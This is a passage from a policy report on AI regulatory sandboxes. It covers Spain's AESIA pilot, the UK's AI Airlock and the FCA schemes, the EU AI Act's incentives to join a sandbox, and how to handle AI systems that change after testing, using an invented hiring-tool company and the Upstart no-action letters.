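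Readers of the guides may not be able to tell a solution that worked in the sandbox from one that officials thought sensible before the tests. Under the decree, officials first drafted the guides and then revised them using participants' comments. They could use a company's information only in fully anonymised form, and needed its consent to present its methods as an example.

The guides came out six months before the sandbox closed, so they could not include anything learned in the final months. AESIA has promised regular updates, including one to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

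The sandbox ended on 12 June 2026 with diplomas for 11 of the 12 systems admitted. The ministry did not explain what happened to the other one. In *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the ministry put the investment at around €4.3 million, funded by Spain's recovery plan. That is about €360,000 per system, although the project also produced the guides. If thousands of companies use the guides, the money may have been well spent even if the 12 participants gained little.

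The decree also required the ministry to publish a report with conclusions, good practices and recommendations. In an August 2026 overview of its digital policy, the ministry presents the 16 guides as the way it shared the sandbox's results. Other companies can learn from guides how to approach a requirement, but they would need an evaluation to know whether that approach worked.

A Spanish government bill from May 2026 would let market surveillance authorities open further sandboxes in their own sectors and would require authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part. AESIA plans new calls for applications under the bill.

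### The AI Airlock for medical AI

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published much more about individual products. It launched its sandbox, the AI Airlock, in 2024 because the rules for medical devices date from a time when devices rarely changed after approval. The Airlock is mainly meant to find out where these rules work badly for AI, and it does not approve devices. Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA's AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer* included the warning that the sandbox is "not a route to market".

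The AI Airlock pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One concerned FAMOS, a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors other companies' medical AI while hospitals use it. In *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025), the MHRA explained that FAMOS is meant to detect safety problems and changes in performance in real time. For example, a hospital could learn that a tool for reading scans had become less accurate after the hospital bought a new scanner. Another product, Lenus Stratify, withdrew from the pilot.

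Seven more technologies took part in the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page lists tools for writing clinical notes, diagnosing cancer, detecting eye disease and supporting obesity treatment. The MHRA used them to study three problems.

The first was how to define what a generative AI product is for. Regulators assess a medical device for a stated purpose, but a generative model can easily go beyond it. For example, if a tool sold for summarising consultations begins adding a likely diagnosis to its summaries, doctors may rely on a function that nobody has validated.

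Another topic was how to keep a product safe as it changes. A manufacturer can set out the changes it expects to make, and how it will check each one, in a *predetermined change control plan*. The MHRA combined this topic with monitoring after release, because a manufacturer needs data from actual use to know whether a change has gone well.

The phase also examined how to measure the performance of AI that analyses samples such as blood or tissue.

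### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA's clearest finding concerns validation, which means showing that a product does what it is supposed to do. *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that performance in real use can be difficult to reproduce in controlled settings. The agency concluded that testing before release may not be enough for medical AI and that monitoring afterwards is critical. Developers should also plan their early tests around the conditions in which people will use the product.

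For example, a note-taking tool might transcribe almost every word correctly when two actors read a script in a quiet room. In a busy clinic, a child may be crying while the patient's daughter interprets, and the doctor may mention a drug and then decide against it. The clinic can learn little from the quiet-room error rate about how often the tool will record the wrong drug.

This result matters for the AI Act because a regulator with direct experience of a sandbox is warning against relying on controlled tests alone. But the warning is a general judgement based on a small number of varied products, and it does not show how much worse the average medical AI performs outside a test or how much monitoring would help.

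The developers also ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves, as the MHRA states in its *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026). The agency helped to formulate the hypotheses and advised on methods. Developers have an interest in presenting their products well, so the case studies are weaker evidence than independent tests would be. But the MHRA published 160 pages of them, which gives other experts an opportunity for criticism that the Spanish guides do not offer.

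Some of the recommendations came from workshops the MHRA held in February 2026, where people with different expertise discussed problems with intended purpose and with monitoring and planned changes. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* covers the workshop on monitoring and changes. Such workshops can reveal a gap in the rules quickly and cheaply, but they cannot measure whether a product is safe.

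In *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the MHRA described the tests as "only a snapshot" of developers' validation work and acknowledged that the pilot had run on tight timelines. It allowed slightly more time in the second phase.

An independent evaluation of the pilot examined how the programme had worked but did not certify the devices. The findings now go to a national commission that advises the MHRA on new rules for AI in healthcare, and the agency has opened applications for a third phase. Changes to those rules would be the best sign that the AI Airlock achieved its main aim.

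### AI in the FCA's sandboxes

The FCA runs several quite different schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox received 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17%, or about 22. It is an enhanced version of the Digital Sandbox, where firms develop early ideas with mentors and with datasets that comply with data protection law. The enhanced version also provides AI tools. Both are closer to testbeds than to regulatory sandboxes, as this report used those terms at the start.

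Companies that sell compliance technology to financial firms submitted 38% of the applications to the Supercharged Sandbox. Such a product might search a bank's transactions for signs of money laundering. It can harm people, for instance by wrongly flagging a customer, who may never learn that the software exists. This makes it more like a high-risk hiring tool than an app that people choose to download.

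The FCA's 2026 review of its innovation services reports how many firms applied to the Supercharged Sandbox, but not how well their tools performed. It also gives no results for AI Live Testing, another of the regulator's AI schemes.

AI firms can also use the original sandbox. About 31% of 2025 applications to that sandbox and the FCA's advice service involved AI. The review describes several firms that the FCA has accepted.

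Count Finance, which offers fully automated financial advice, tested its app in the live market. The test covered the algorithm's performance, internal controls and reporting. It closely resembles the robo-advice example from the FCA's 2015 plan. Bourn AI used generative AI and banking data to assess credit for small businesses. The FCA says it learned about the risks of automated advice from Count Finance's test and about responsible use of AI in lending from Bourn AI's. The FCA does not report how often Count Finance's app gave unsuitable advice or how many of Bourn AI's borrowers failed to repay.

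A third firm, Amplifi, uses AI to make financial and legal information clearer for customers. It took part in the Digital Sandbox in 2020 and 2021, spent 2022 and 2023 in the original sandbox, and won another place there in 2026. Moving from experiments with data to tests with customers seems sensible. The FCA reports that Amplifi then raised about £2.7 million but does not say whether customers understood the information better.

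### What evidence of safety would require

Suppose a credit-scoring tool wrongly rejects 12% of reliable borrowers when it enters a sandbox and 8% when it leaves. The tool has improved, but the company might have fixed the problem anyway while preparing for the AI Act. As in the studies of sandbox firms' funding, researchers would need a comparison with similar tools outside the sandbox. Measuring the error rate again a year after launch would show whether the improvement lasted.

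The Spanish announcements and the FCA's review contain no such figures. The sandboxes may still have made products safer. A company that has to document its risks and measure bias will probably find some faults it would otherwise have missed, and probing questions from an official may reveal more. But outsiders cannot estimate the size of this benefit or compare it with the cost.

The funding studies could use commercial databases. No comparable database records how many job applicants a hiring tool has wrongly rejected, so research on AI sandboxes will depend much more on what the authorities publish.

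Spain may already hold some of the missing evidence. Under the decree, each participant that completed the sandbox receives a report assessing its results, and the ministry may use anonymised information in public documents. It could publish a list of the faults that companies found and how they corrected them. Anonymity would be difficult with only twelve participants, because readers could recognise the only emergency-call system. The ministry could ask a company for consent to publish details that might identify it, and the company might agree if it has already fixed the fault.

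## What does a company gain when there is no licence to obtain?

No company has to enter an AI sandbox, so the authorities will learn only from companies they can attract. The FCA could attract start-ups with a cheaper licence, but most providers of high-risk AI can launch without anyone's permission. An AI sandbox mainly offers them advice, which is valuable to a small company with a difficult legal question but much less so to a large company with its own lawyers.

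### Who decides whether a product goes on sale

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, most providers of listed high-risk systems check their own compliance. Sifter, the invented company whose tool ranks job applicants, can start selling once it has completed this check. The authority that runs the sandbox can't offer Sifter early entry to the market because it doesn't control entry.

| | FCA sandbox | AI Act sandbox, for a system like Sifter's |
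|---|---|---|
| Legal barrier | The firm needs a licence before it can trade | The product has to meet requirements, which the provider checks itself |
| Relief offered | A limited licence, and sometimes a waiver of FCA rules | No fines under the Act if the company follows the plan and the guidance |
| What exit brings | The firm can ask the FCA to lift the limits on its licence | Written proof and an exit report, which the company can use as evidence |
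| Who supervises afterwards | The FCA | Market surveillance authorities |

Some systems do need outside approval. Providers of biometric AI, such as facial recognition, can avoid using an outside assessor (a notified body) only if they apply official standards. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's safety law, and some of these laws let manufacturers go without an outside assessor if they follow official standards. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI can do this only if they also apply standards or EU specifications that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. Until those standards or specifications exist, more manufacturers will need a notified body.

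Notified bodies must be independent, so a sandbox authority can't promise their approval. The AI Office comes closest to the FCA's position because it is responsible for any outside assessment of the systems it supervises, but the European Union requires the Commission to entrust that work to notified bodies. The AI Office's remit also excludes AI in regulated products, so its responsibility for outside assessment would mostly concern biometrics.

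*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes three scenarios: self-assessment, a sandbox and assessment by a notified body. A company that uses the sandbox still has to complete one of the other two before launch, whereas the FCA's restricted authorisation was already a licence.

### How much relief the sandbox gives

The sandbox's protection from fines seems more valuable to large companies, which face higher maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to 3% of turnover, or €60 million, whereas Sifter could be fined at most €45,000. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum for small companies to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would have risked a fine of €15 million under the original Act and now risks €3 million, so it has less reason to seek protection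 in a sandbox.

Companies also have little to be fined for while they are still testing. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the Act does not cover testing and development before launch, except for tests in real-world conditions. If Sifter runs its tool on old applications in its own office, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, law professor Deirdre Ahern thinks the Act's relevant provisions probably apply inside a sandbox. She cites the protection from fines as confirmation, because it spares participants a penalty without declaring that they complied with the law. If she is right, the sandbox partly protects companies from a risk they would not face if they tested in-house. Data protection fines, which the protection can also cover, are a more realistic worry.

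The permission to reuse personal data will attract few companies. It covers only certain public-interest projects, and Ahern expects the conditions to be burdensome enough to deter some eligible companies.

Other European sandboxes can be more generous. On 4 December 2026, the Council announced that member states had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. Participants can receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation containing the principles is non-binding, and Divissenko (2026) interprets it in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

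Ahern argues that the EU should justify such differences between its sandboxes. One justification she suggests is that exemptions make sense when a government is still working out new rules, whereas the AI Act already provides rules that companies need help applying. An exemption from the high-risk requirements would also do little for most AI providers, since these requirements barely restrict testing before launch. Data protection and equality law restrict it more, but exemptions from those would weaken protection for the people whose data or job applications a company uses.

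### Would companies join for advice alone?

Ahern doubts that the offer will attract enough companies. People who advise on the AI Act have suggested that larger firms may prefer to rely on lawyers and their own testing, because a sandbox could prolong and duplicate the work. Small start-ups have fewer alternatives. Ahern acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal.

Spain's experience is more encouraging. Its sandbox received 44 applications before the high-risk duties applied. Only four firms used Australia's financial exemption in its first year, and it came with little individual help. The two schemes are too different to support a firm conclusion, and Spain's may have been unusually attractive because it was the first in Europe. But the comparison is consistent with what participants in the FCA's sandbox said about the value of talking to the regulator.

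Advice is particularly useful where the law depends on judgement. Ahern notes that a provider may worry about missing a risk that an authority later considers foreseeable. Suppose Sifter and the authority draw up a list of risks together and neither thinks of employment gaps. If the problem appears after launch, Sifter still has to fix it, but has a better argument that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable.

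Companies can also get advice outside a sandbox. The AI Office has planned a service desk to answer small companies' questions in all EU languages, and national authorities can offer guidance. A service desk may be able to tell Sifter whether its tool counts as high-risk. It can't easily tell Sifter how much of an application a recruiter has to read, because the answer depends partly on how recruiters behave when they see the scores. A sandbox has the clearest advantage for questions like this, where the authority needs test results before it can give useful advice.

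Authorities could make their sandboxes more attractive by offering practical help. Ahern suggests computing power and synthetic datasets, which would let a start-up do some of its testing without personal data.

### Time and disclosure

Even a free sandbox takes up a small company's time. If two of Sifter's twelve employees spend half their working hours on the project from November 2027 to June 2028, that adds up to eight months of full-time work for one person. At €5,000 a month, this costs €40,000, almost as much as the maximum fine Sifter would face for most breaches of the high-risk duties. The company also loses whatever it would have earned by launching earlier. Protection from fines alone can't justify this, so joining makes sense only if Sifter also expects a better product or fewer legal problems later.

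The company must also show officials its work. Ahern expects some innovators to hesitate before disclosing algorithms and trade secrets to an authority that may also be dealing with their competitors. Spain tried to reassure applicants by promising permanent confidentiality for their business secrets.

Even with confidentiality, the authority could dislike what it sees and suspend the test. The FCA also enforced the rules it advised on, but a start-up that needed a licence had to show the FCA its plans anyway. Sifter could launch without any official examining its tool, so the sandbox means extra disclosure for Sifter.

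This could affect which companies apply. A provider that suspects its system is biased has the most to learn from a supervised test but also the most reason to avoid one. If such companies stay away, the authorities will mainly see systems whose developers were already confident in them.

Liability may also deter companies from joining, since participants remain liable for harm to third parties. Ahern suggests requiring them to take out insurance. That would make compensation more reliable and limit a start-up's possible losses, though the premium would be another cost.

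### Testing without a sandbox

A company that wants to test on real people does not need a sandbox either. Article 60 lets providers of high-risk systems run real-world tests before launch, alone or with an organisation that plans to use the system. They must have a real-world testing plan and meet the Act's conditions.

Sifter could use this route to test its tool at the logistics company without having to win one of a limited number of sandbox places, and it could concentrate on the test it wanted. Ahern expects this route to attract well-resourced companies and describes the tests as unsupervised, although the Act still gives market surveillance authorities a role. Some companies may instead pay for a private testing service labelled a sandbox.

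Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses, such as hiring and credit. The Omnibus extended it to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices, but other laws on how companies may test those products still apply.

A new provision, Article 60a, covers products such as cars, aircraft and machinery, whose own safety laws will incorporate the Act's high-risk requirements. Member states can choose whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. A state that allows them must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it and require each company to agree a testing plan with the relevant authority. The authorities must also cooperate to remove practical obstacles, for example when a company needs access to public infrastructure.

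Article 60a may be available for these products well before an AI sandbox, which may not be open to machinery until August 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions became applicable on 2 August 2026, a year before the deadline for national sandboxes.

A company that tests under Article 60 does not get an exit report or the sandbox's protection from fines, and no authority has to help it interpret the results. The lack of help matters most for Sifter, which wants to know what counts as enough human oversight. A company that already understands its duties and only needs performance data may do better outside the sandbox.

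### Would investors still respond?

In the UK, one study found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, though another found no significant effect. Ahern takes the positive evidence as a sign that investors welcome a possible reduction in regulatory risk. Whether AI companies can expect the same depends on why investors put more money into those firms.

Funding rose before most firms had test results or could have obtained a full licence, which gives some reason for optimism. If investors valued the regulator's selection of the firm, an AI authority's selection might reassure them too. But nearly all the start-ups in the early cohorts needed a restricted authorisation, so investors may have seen admission as the first step towards a licence. Comparing those start-ups with sandbox firms that needed no new licence would help separate the two explanations.

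Investors may also learn less about a company from its admission to an AI sandbox than from its admission to the FCA's, which accepted only a third of applicants in the cohort years. The Act requires AI sandboxes to offer broad and equal access and keep up with demand. The closer an authority gets to that goal, the less an investor can infer from a place.

An AI company could still use what it learns to persuade investors. Sifter could say that it found and corrected a problem with employment gaps and obtained written proof of its sandbox work. That might reassure an investor worried about a discrimination scandal. The benefit would probably come later than in the UK, after the test, and a company with poor results would gain nothing. The effect therefore seems likely to be smaller than in the UK, but no one has measured it.

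### Should exit carry a presumption of conformity?

The law does not currently grant a presumption of conformity to systems that complete a sandbox. The EU could make sandboxes more attractive by adding one.

Marcelin explains that Claudio Novelli and colleagues divide a sandbox into the periods before, during and after testing, and argue that the design of each affects whether companies will join. For the last period, they want a clear exit route and a simpler conformity assessment. Ahern quotes their argument that a presumption would help make assessments "genuinely simplified and accelerated". Otherwise, a company might test its system for accuracy under one authority's supervision, then have to repeat much of the work for a notified body.

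This argument is strongest for medical devices and other products that need an outside assessor. Sifter assesses its own tool, so it does not have to wait for one. A presumption would still help Sifter after launch, because an authority that doubted the tool would have to show what was wrong with it.

The main objection to a legal presumption is safety. Ahern notes the concern that sandboxes can already create a false impression that a product is safe, and a presumption would give that impression official backing. It would also pressure notified bodies to accept another authority's conclusions, despite their duty of independence.

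A presumption based on a sandbox would also be less fair than one based on an official standard, which is open to any company that follows the standard. Only companies that got a place in the sandbox would benefit, and their competitors might never see the report behind the presumption. Companies would also have more reason to look for the most lenient authority, since participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU.

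A general presumption therefore seems hard to defend, especially for a project that examined only one or two legal questions. A narrower version would be more reasonable. For example, if a notified body had helped design an accuracy test, it could accept the results for the tested version of the system and examine everything else as usual. The Omnibus takes a similarly limited approach to cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but still has to meet the AI Act's other requirements.

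As a compromise under the existing law, Luxembourg plans to give sandbox participants what it calls an assurance of compliance and leave certification to notified bodies. This may help a company prepare, but customers could easily mistake an "assurance" for an approval.

### Late duties and missing standards

The delay to the high-risk duties weakens one reason to join a sandbox now, because Sifter can't be fined for breaching them until they apply on 2 December 2027. But it still has to design a product that will comply, and the official standards that should explain how are late. For now, advice from a sandbox authority may be the best guide.

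That advice could become outdated. Ahern warns that sandbox authorities may interpret the Act differently from the standards. Suppose Sifter's authority accepts that a recruiter needs to read an application only if it is going to be rejected, and a later standard also requires a second reviewer. Sifter could defend its approach, but it would have to redesign the tool to gain the presumption of conformity that comes with following the standard. The Czech Republic may reduce this risk by having its national standards agency set up the sandbox.

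Once the standards arrive, many companies will probably find it easier to follow them than to negotiate a sandbox plan. But standards are less likely to settle questions about fundamental rights, such as how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable. Sandboxes may remain useful for those questions long after standards cover the technical ones.

In the meantime, some companies will launch early to avoid the new duties. For systems intended for public authorities, this only postpones the work, because those systems must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway. Launching early also rules out help from a sandbox, since sandboxes accept only systems that have not yet launched. A company that sells a welfare-assessment tool to a city in autumn 2027 can't later bring it to a sandbox for help in meeting the 2030 deadline.

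## What is a test worth once the AI system changes?

A sandbox test covers one version of an AI system, used on one group of people for a few months. After launch, only some changes oblige the provider to assess the system again, and some happen without anyone touching the software. Measurements from the test can go out of date within months. How long they stay useful depends mostly on what the provider checks after leaving the sandbox.

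### How a tested system turns into a different one

Sifter, the invented company whose tool ranks job applicants, ends its sandbox test on 30 June 2028 and launches in September. It has evidence about one version of the tool, which put 22 women among its top 60 applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs.

Sifter plans to retrain the part of its tool that ranks applicants every quarter, using recent applications. Each retraining shifts the scores, perhaps more for some groups than for others. Sifter could also let the tool learn continuously from recruiters' choices, but then there would be no fixed version to test. If recruiters mostly pick people from the top of the list, the tool would learn to prefer the kind of applicant it already ranks highly.

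The company that supplies the language model can also change the tool by replacing the model with a newer one. Sifter may not have asked for the upgrade and may know little about how the new model differs.

Employers also make changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a retailer that buys a screening tool for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess staff for promotion and feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, types of data the vendor never tested it on. An employer can also lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the tool's settings, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code.

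The applicants may change even if the tool doesn't. If most people started using chatbots to write their CVs, differences in wording that once helped the tool tell applicants apart would fade, and its rankings would get worse. Engineers call this kind of change *drift*.

CERRE adds a hospital example in which the change happens in a connected system. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms afterwards. The first vendor updates its system with data on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system now receives risk scores that mean something slightly different from the ones its own vendor tested it with. It could miss patients who are getting worse, even though its own software has not changed.

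Legal advice from a sandbox is likely to stay valid longer than the measurements. If the authority has told Sifter that a recruiter must read an application before rejecting it, that advice probably still applies when Sifter adopts a new language model. The figure of 22 women in the top 60 may no longer hold after the first retraining.

### The Upstart case

The best-documented example of a regulator trying to keep up with a changing AI system comes from US consumer lending. Upstart runs a platform that banks use to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Its model uses education and employment history as well as ordinary credit data, which raised the question of whether it might discriminate unlawfully.

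In September 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The CFPB (2017) limited this assurance to the model as Upstart had described it and could revoke the letter if a material feature changed. Upstart also had to notify the regulator before considering new variables for the model, according to LexBlog's *CFPB issues no-action letter to alternative credit lending platform* (2017).

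Like a sandbox, the arrangement was temporary and conditional, and it gave the CFPB regular data. But Upstart was already lending to the public at full scale, so the agency could follow the model in use for years instead of watching a six-month trial.

Ficklin and Watkins (2019) published the main results for the CFPB in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used only ordinary credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and its average interest rates were 16% lower. It approved applicants with middling credit scores about twice as often. Compared with the traditional model, it showed no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under the compliance plan. Upstart ran these tests itself, and the CFPB did not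 repeat them.

The results soon went out of date. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) reported the same comparison for two successive years:

| Upstart's model compared with a traditional one | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional applicants approved | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in the average interest rate | 3.57 percentage points | 4.79 percentage points |

In 2018, Upstart's model approved 27% more people than the traditional model would have, and in 2019 it approved 44% more. The CFPB published the 27% figure in August 2019, before the company had reported the 44%. The change favoured borrowers, but a regulator relying on the older figure would have underestimated how many more people the model was approving in 2019. Both figures come from the company, and some of the increase may reflect a different mix of applicants instead of a better model.

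Upstart had released nine major versions of the model since 2014, roughly one every eight months, and many minor ones. At that pace, if a regulator spent six months testing a new version, the next major version would replace it about two months later.

The second letter, issued in November 2020 for three years, came with closer monitoring. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), Upstart had to report how its customers and the model's performance changed over time, test periodically for unequal effects on different groups, and look for less discriminatory alternatives. It also had to give the CFPB access to the code used for these checks and notify the agency of significant changes to the model before making them.

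This last condition ended the arrangement. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned a large update to its model, with many new variables. The CFPB asked for more time to examine them. Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022) explains that Upstart instead asked for the letter to expire early, because it needed to respond quickly to changes in the credit markets. The CFPB terminated the letter on 8 June, almost eighteen months before it was due to expire.

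In the termination order, the CFPB said that it had never endorsed the model and had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke anti-discrimination law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). After nearly five years of letters and reports, the regulator still had no view on the question that had led Upstart to request a letter.

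Upstart evidently valued the freedom to update its model more than protection from enforcement. But the protection may also have become less appealing because the CFPB had said a month earlier that its no-action letters and sandbox had "proved to be ineffective", as Banking Dive reported. A company might have waited longer if the regulator had still believed in the programme.

### An independent check that came too late

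Others besides the CFPB also struggled to keep up. In December 2020 Upstart and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax test Upstart's model independently.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that the model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants (for example, 44% compared with 50%). The gap was large enough for the monitors to look for a fairer version, though it did not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. They identified one that would probably have predicted repayment well enough while reducing the gap.

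Upstart updated its model before the monitors had finished their work. They saw no point in suggesting an improvement to an outdated model, so they recommended that Upstart apply their method to its current model and future versions.

The monitors' reports also show that results for a particular group can change after a test. In early 2021, Hispanic applicants were approved at a slightly higher rate than white applicants. A year later, Upstart reported a lower rate for Hispanic applicants, though the gap was too small to meet the monitors' threshold for concern. The model may not be the cause, because the monitors calculated the first figure and the company calculated the second, and the applicants had also changed.

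Upstart later adopted nearly all the recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The two sides could not agree on how closely a fairer model had to match the accuracy of the existing one. A method can therefore remain useful after the version it was developed on has been replaced, if the company is willing to keep using it.

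### Financial products change too

Companies also change insurance policies and savings apps after testing them in the FCA's sandbox. The sandbox is still considered worthwhile, mainly because the FCA continues to supervise the firms. A licensed firm must keep meeting the conditions of its licence, and the FCA can restrict or withdraw the licence if it does not. When Laka, the bicycle insurer, changes its product, it is still answerable to the regulator that supervised its test.

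An AI sandbox ends with a report on one version of the system. The provider usually has no licence that the authority could restrict, and a different authority may supervise the product afterwards.

The difference is smaller than it appears, because market surveillance authorities can still act against a system after launch, and the FCA does not retest every product whenever a firm changes it.

AI is harder to supervise because changes to a system are difficult to see. If an insurer raises its monthly cap, customers and the regulator can read the new figure in the policy. But a recruiter who sees that an AI system scored an applicant 71 cannot tell that it would have scored the same applicant 84 before last week's update.

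The Upstart case also suggests that continued supervision isn't enough on its own. The CFPB received regular reports and advance notice of changes, and it had the power to end the arrangement, but it still could not review a large update as quickly as the company wanted to release it.

### What the AI Act requires after launch

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use this data to check that the system still complies. The provider must set out how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

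The system must also record events automatically while it runs. These logs should help the provider and the employer work out what happened when something goes wrong. Employers that use the system must monitor it and tell the provider if they think it presents a risk.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to the AI Office instead.

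Incident reports work better for sudden failures than for gradual ones. Someone will probably notice if a software error makes the tool reject every applicant from one city. But if women's share of the top ranks falls by one percentage point every quarter, there is no single incident to report.

Sifter's monitoring data will also lack job performance results for most applicants the tool ranks low, because the employer rarely hires them. Sifter can discover that a highly ranked applicant did badly in the job, but it will seldom learn that a low-ranked one would have done well. It therefore needs to run deliberate tests as well as collect data from normal use.

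### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act's strongest provision on changes to a system is the rule on substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment.

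The definition covers only changes made after launch. If Sifter replaces its language model in August 2028, between leaving the sandbox and starting to sell the tool, the replacement is not a substantial modification. Sifter has to assess the new version before launch, as it would any other product, but its exit report will describe a version that no customer used.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after launch are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Sifter could therefore let its tool learn from recruiters' choices, but only within the limits it had assessed.

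Suppose that in March 2029 the supplier announces that it will retire the old language model in 60 days. Sifter connects the new one and reruns the tool on the 300 applications from the first phase of its sandbox test, which it has kept on a valid legal basis. The ranking now agrees with experienced recruiters more often, but the top 60 includes 17 women, down from 22.

Sifter finds the reason after a week. In the sandbox, it had removed employment dates, which stopped the tool from penalising career breaks. The new language model is better at understanding text and recognises a break from phrases such as "returning to work after raising my children". The upgrade has brought back most of the problem, while making the tool look more accurate overall.

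If Sifter did not plan for a new model, the switch is very likely a substantial modification, because it affects compliance with the requirements on bias. Sifter must either fix the problem and complete a new conformity assessment or stop offering the tool when the old model disappears. CERRE notes that, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects the modification leaves unaffected.

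Sifter will also carry out the new assessment itself, as it did the first one. No authority has to approve the new version or Sifter's decision on whether the change was substantial.

Other changes lead to different results. The table applies the definition to Sifter's tool, drawing partly on CERRE's examples:

| Change | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining that stays within limits set in the initial assessment | No |
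| Retraining that pushes the results on bias outside those limits | Probably |
| A new language model that Sifter planned for and that passes the planned tests | Probably not |
| A new language model that Sifter did not plan for and that affects accuracy or bias | Very likely |
| An employer uses the tool for office jobs as well as warehouse jobs | Unclear |
| An employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear |
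| An employer uses the tool to decide on promotions | Probably |
| Applicants change, but the tool stays the same | No, but Sifter must monitor the effects and correct any breach |

In the promotion example, the employer would become the provider of the modified tool and have to do the assessment. Under the amended Article 25 on EUR-Lex, Sifter would have to share its technical documentation and any known limitations, unless it had clearly ruled out such changes. The employer would then learn about the problem with career breaks even if it had never seen the exit report.

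Article 96 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which may clarify the unclear cases. The AI Office was working on them in June 2026. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series of papers, though CERRE says the work is independent.

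CERRE also recognises that, under that approach, a provider could make many small updates, none of them substantial, and end up with a very different system. If each quarterly retraining lowered women's share of Sifter's top ranks by one percentage point, that share would fall from 37% to 29% in two years. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on the combined effect of small changes, but warns that these would add to companies' work. The extra work seems justified for a hiring tool, since the provider would only have to compare the current version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with the previous one.

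### Agreeing changes in advance

The most promising remedy is a predetermined change control plan, which lists expected changes and a test for each. The UK's AI Airlock studied these plans, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts them for medical devices, so a manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time. The AI Act could allow similar plans, because its definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment.

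Because Sifter cannot describe a language model that does not exist yet, its plan can instead describe the test that a new model must pass. The plan might allow a replacement only if the ranking agrees with recruiters at least as often as before and the top 60 still includes at least 19 women. The new model in the example would fail, so Sifter would know to fix the tool before releasing the update. Sifter would need to add new applications to the test regularly, because a company that keeps adjusting its tool to the same 300 can eventually pass without treating new applicants any better.

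Such a plan might have saved the Upstart arrangement. If the company and the CFPB had agreed in advance which tests new variables had to pass, Upstart could have added each variable as soon as it passed and sent the CFPB the results afterwards. But a plan broad enough to cover any number of new variables would have given the CFPB little control.

Breadth is a problem under the AI Act too. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the initial assessment, because a wide definition means fewer new assessments later. A company that assesses its own system could write that it "may replace the language model from time to time" and claim to have planned every future replacement. The system could launch without anyone outside the company having read the plan.

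In a sandbox, Sifter and the authority could use test results to write the plan together and agree on what counts as an unacceptable drop. Their agreement would not bind a market surveillance authority, but Sifter could show that it based its limits on evidence rather than convenience.

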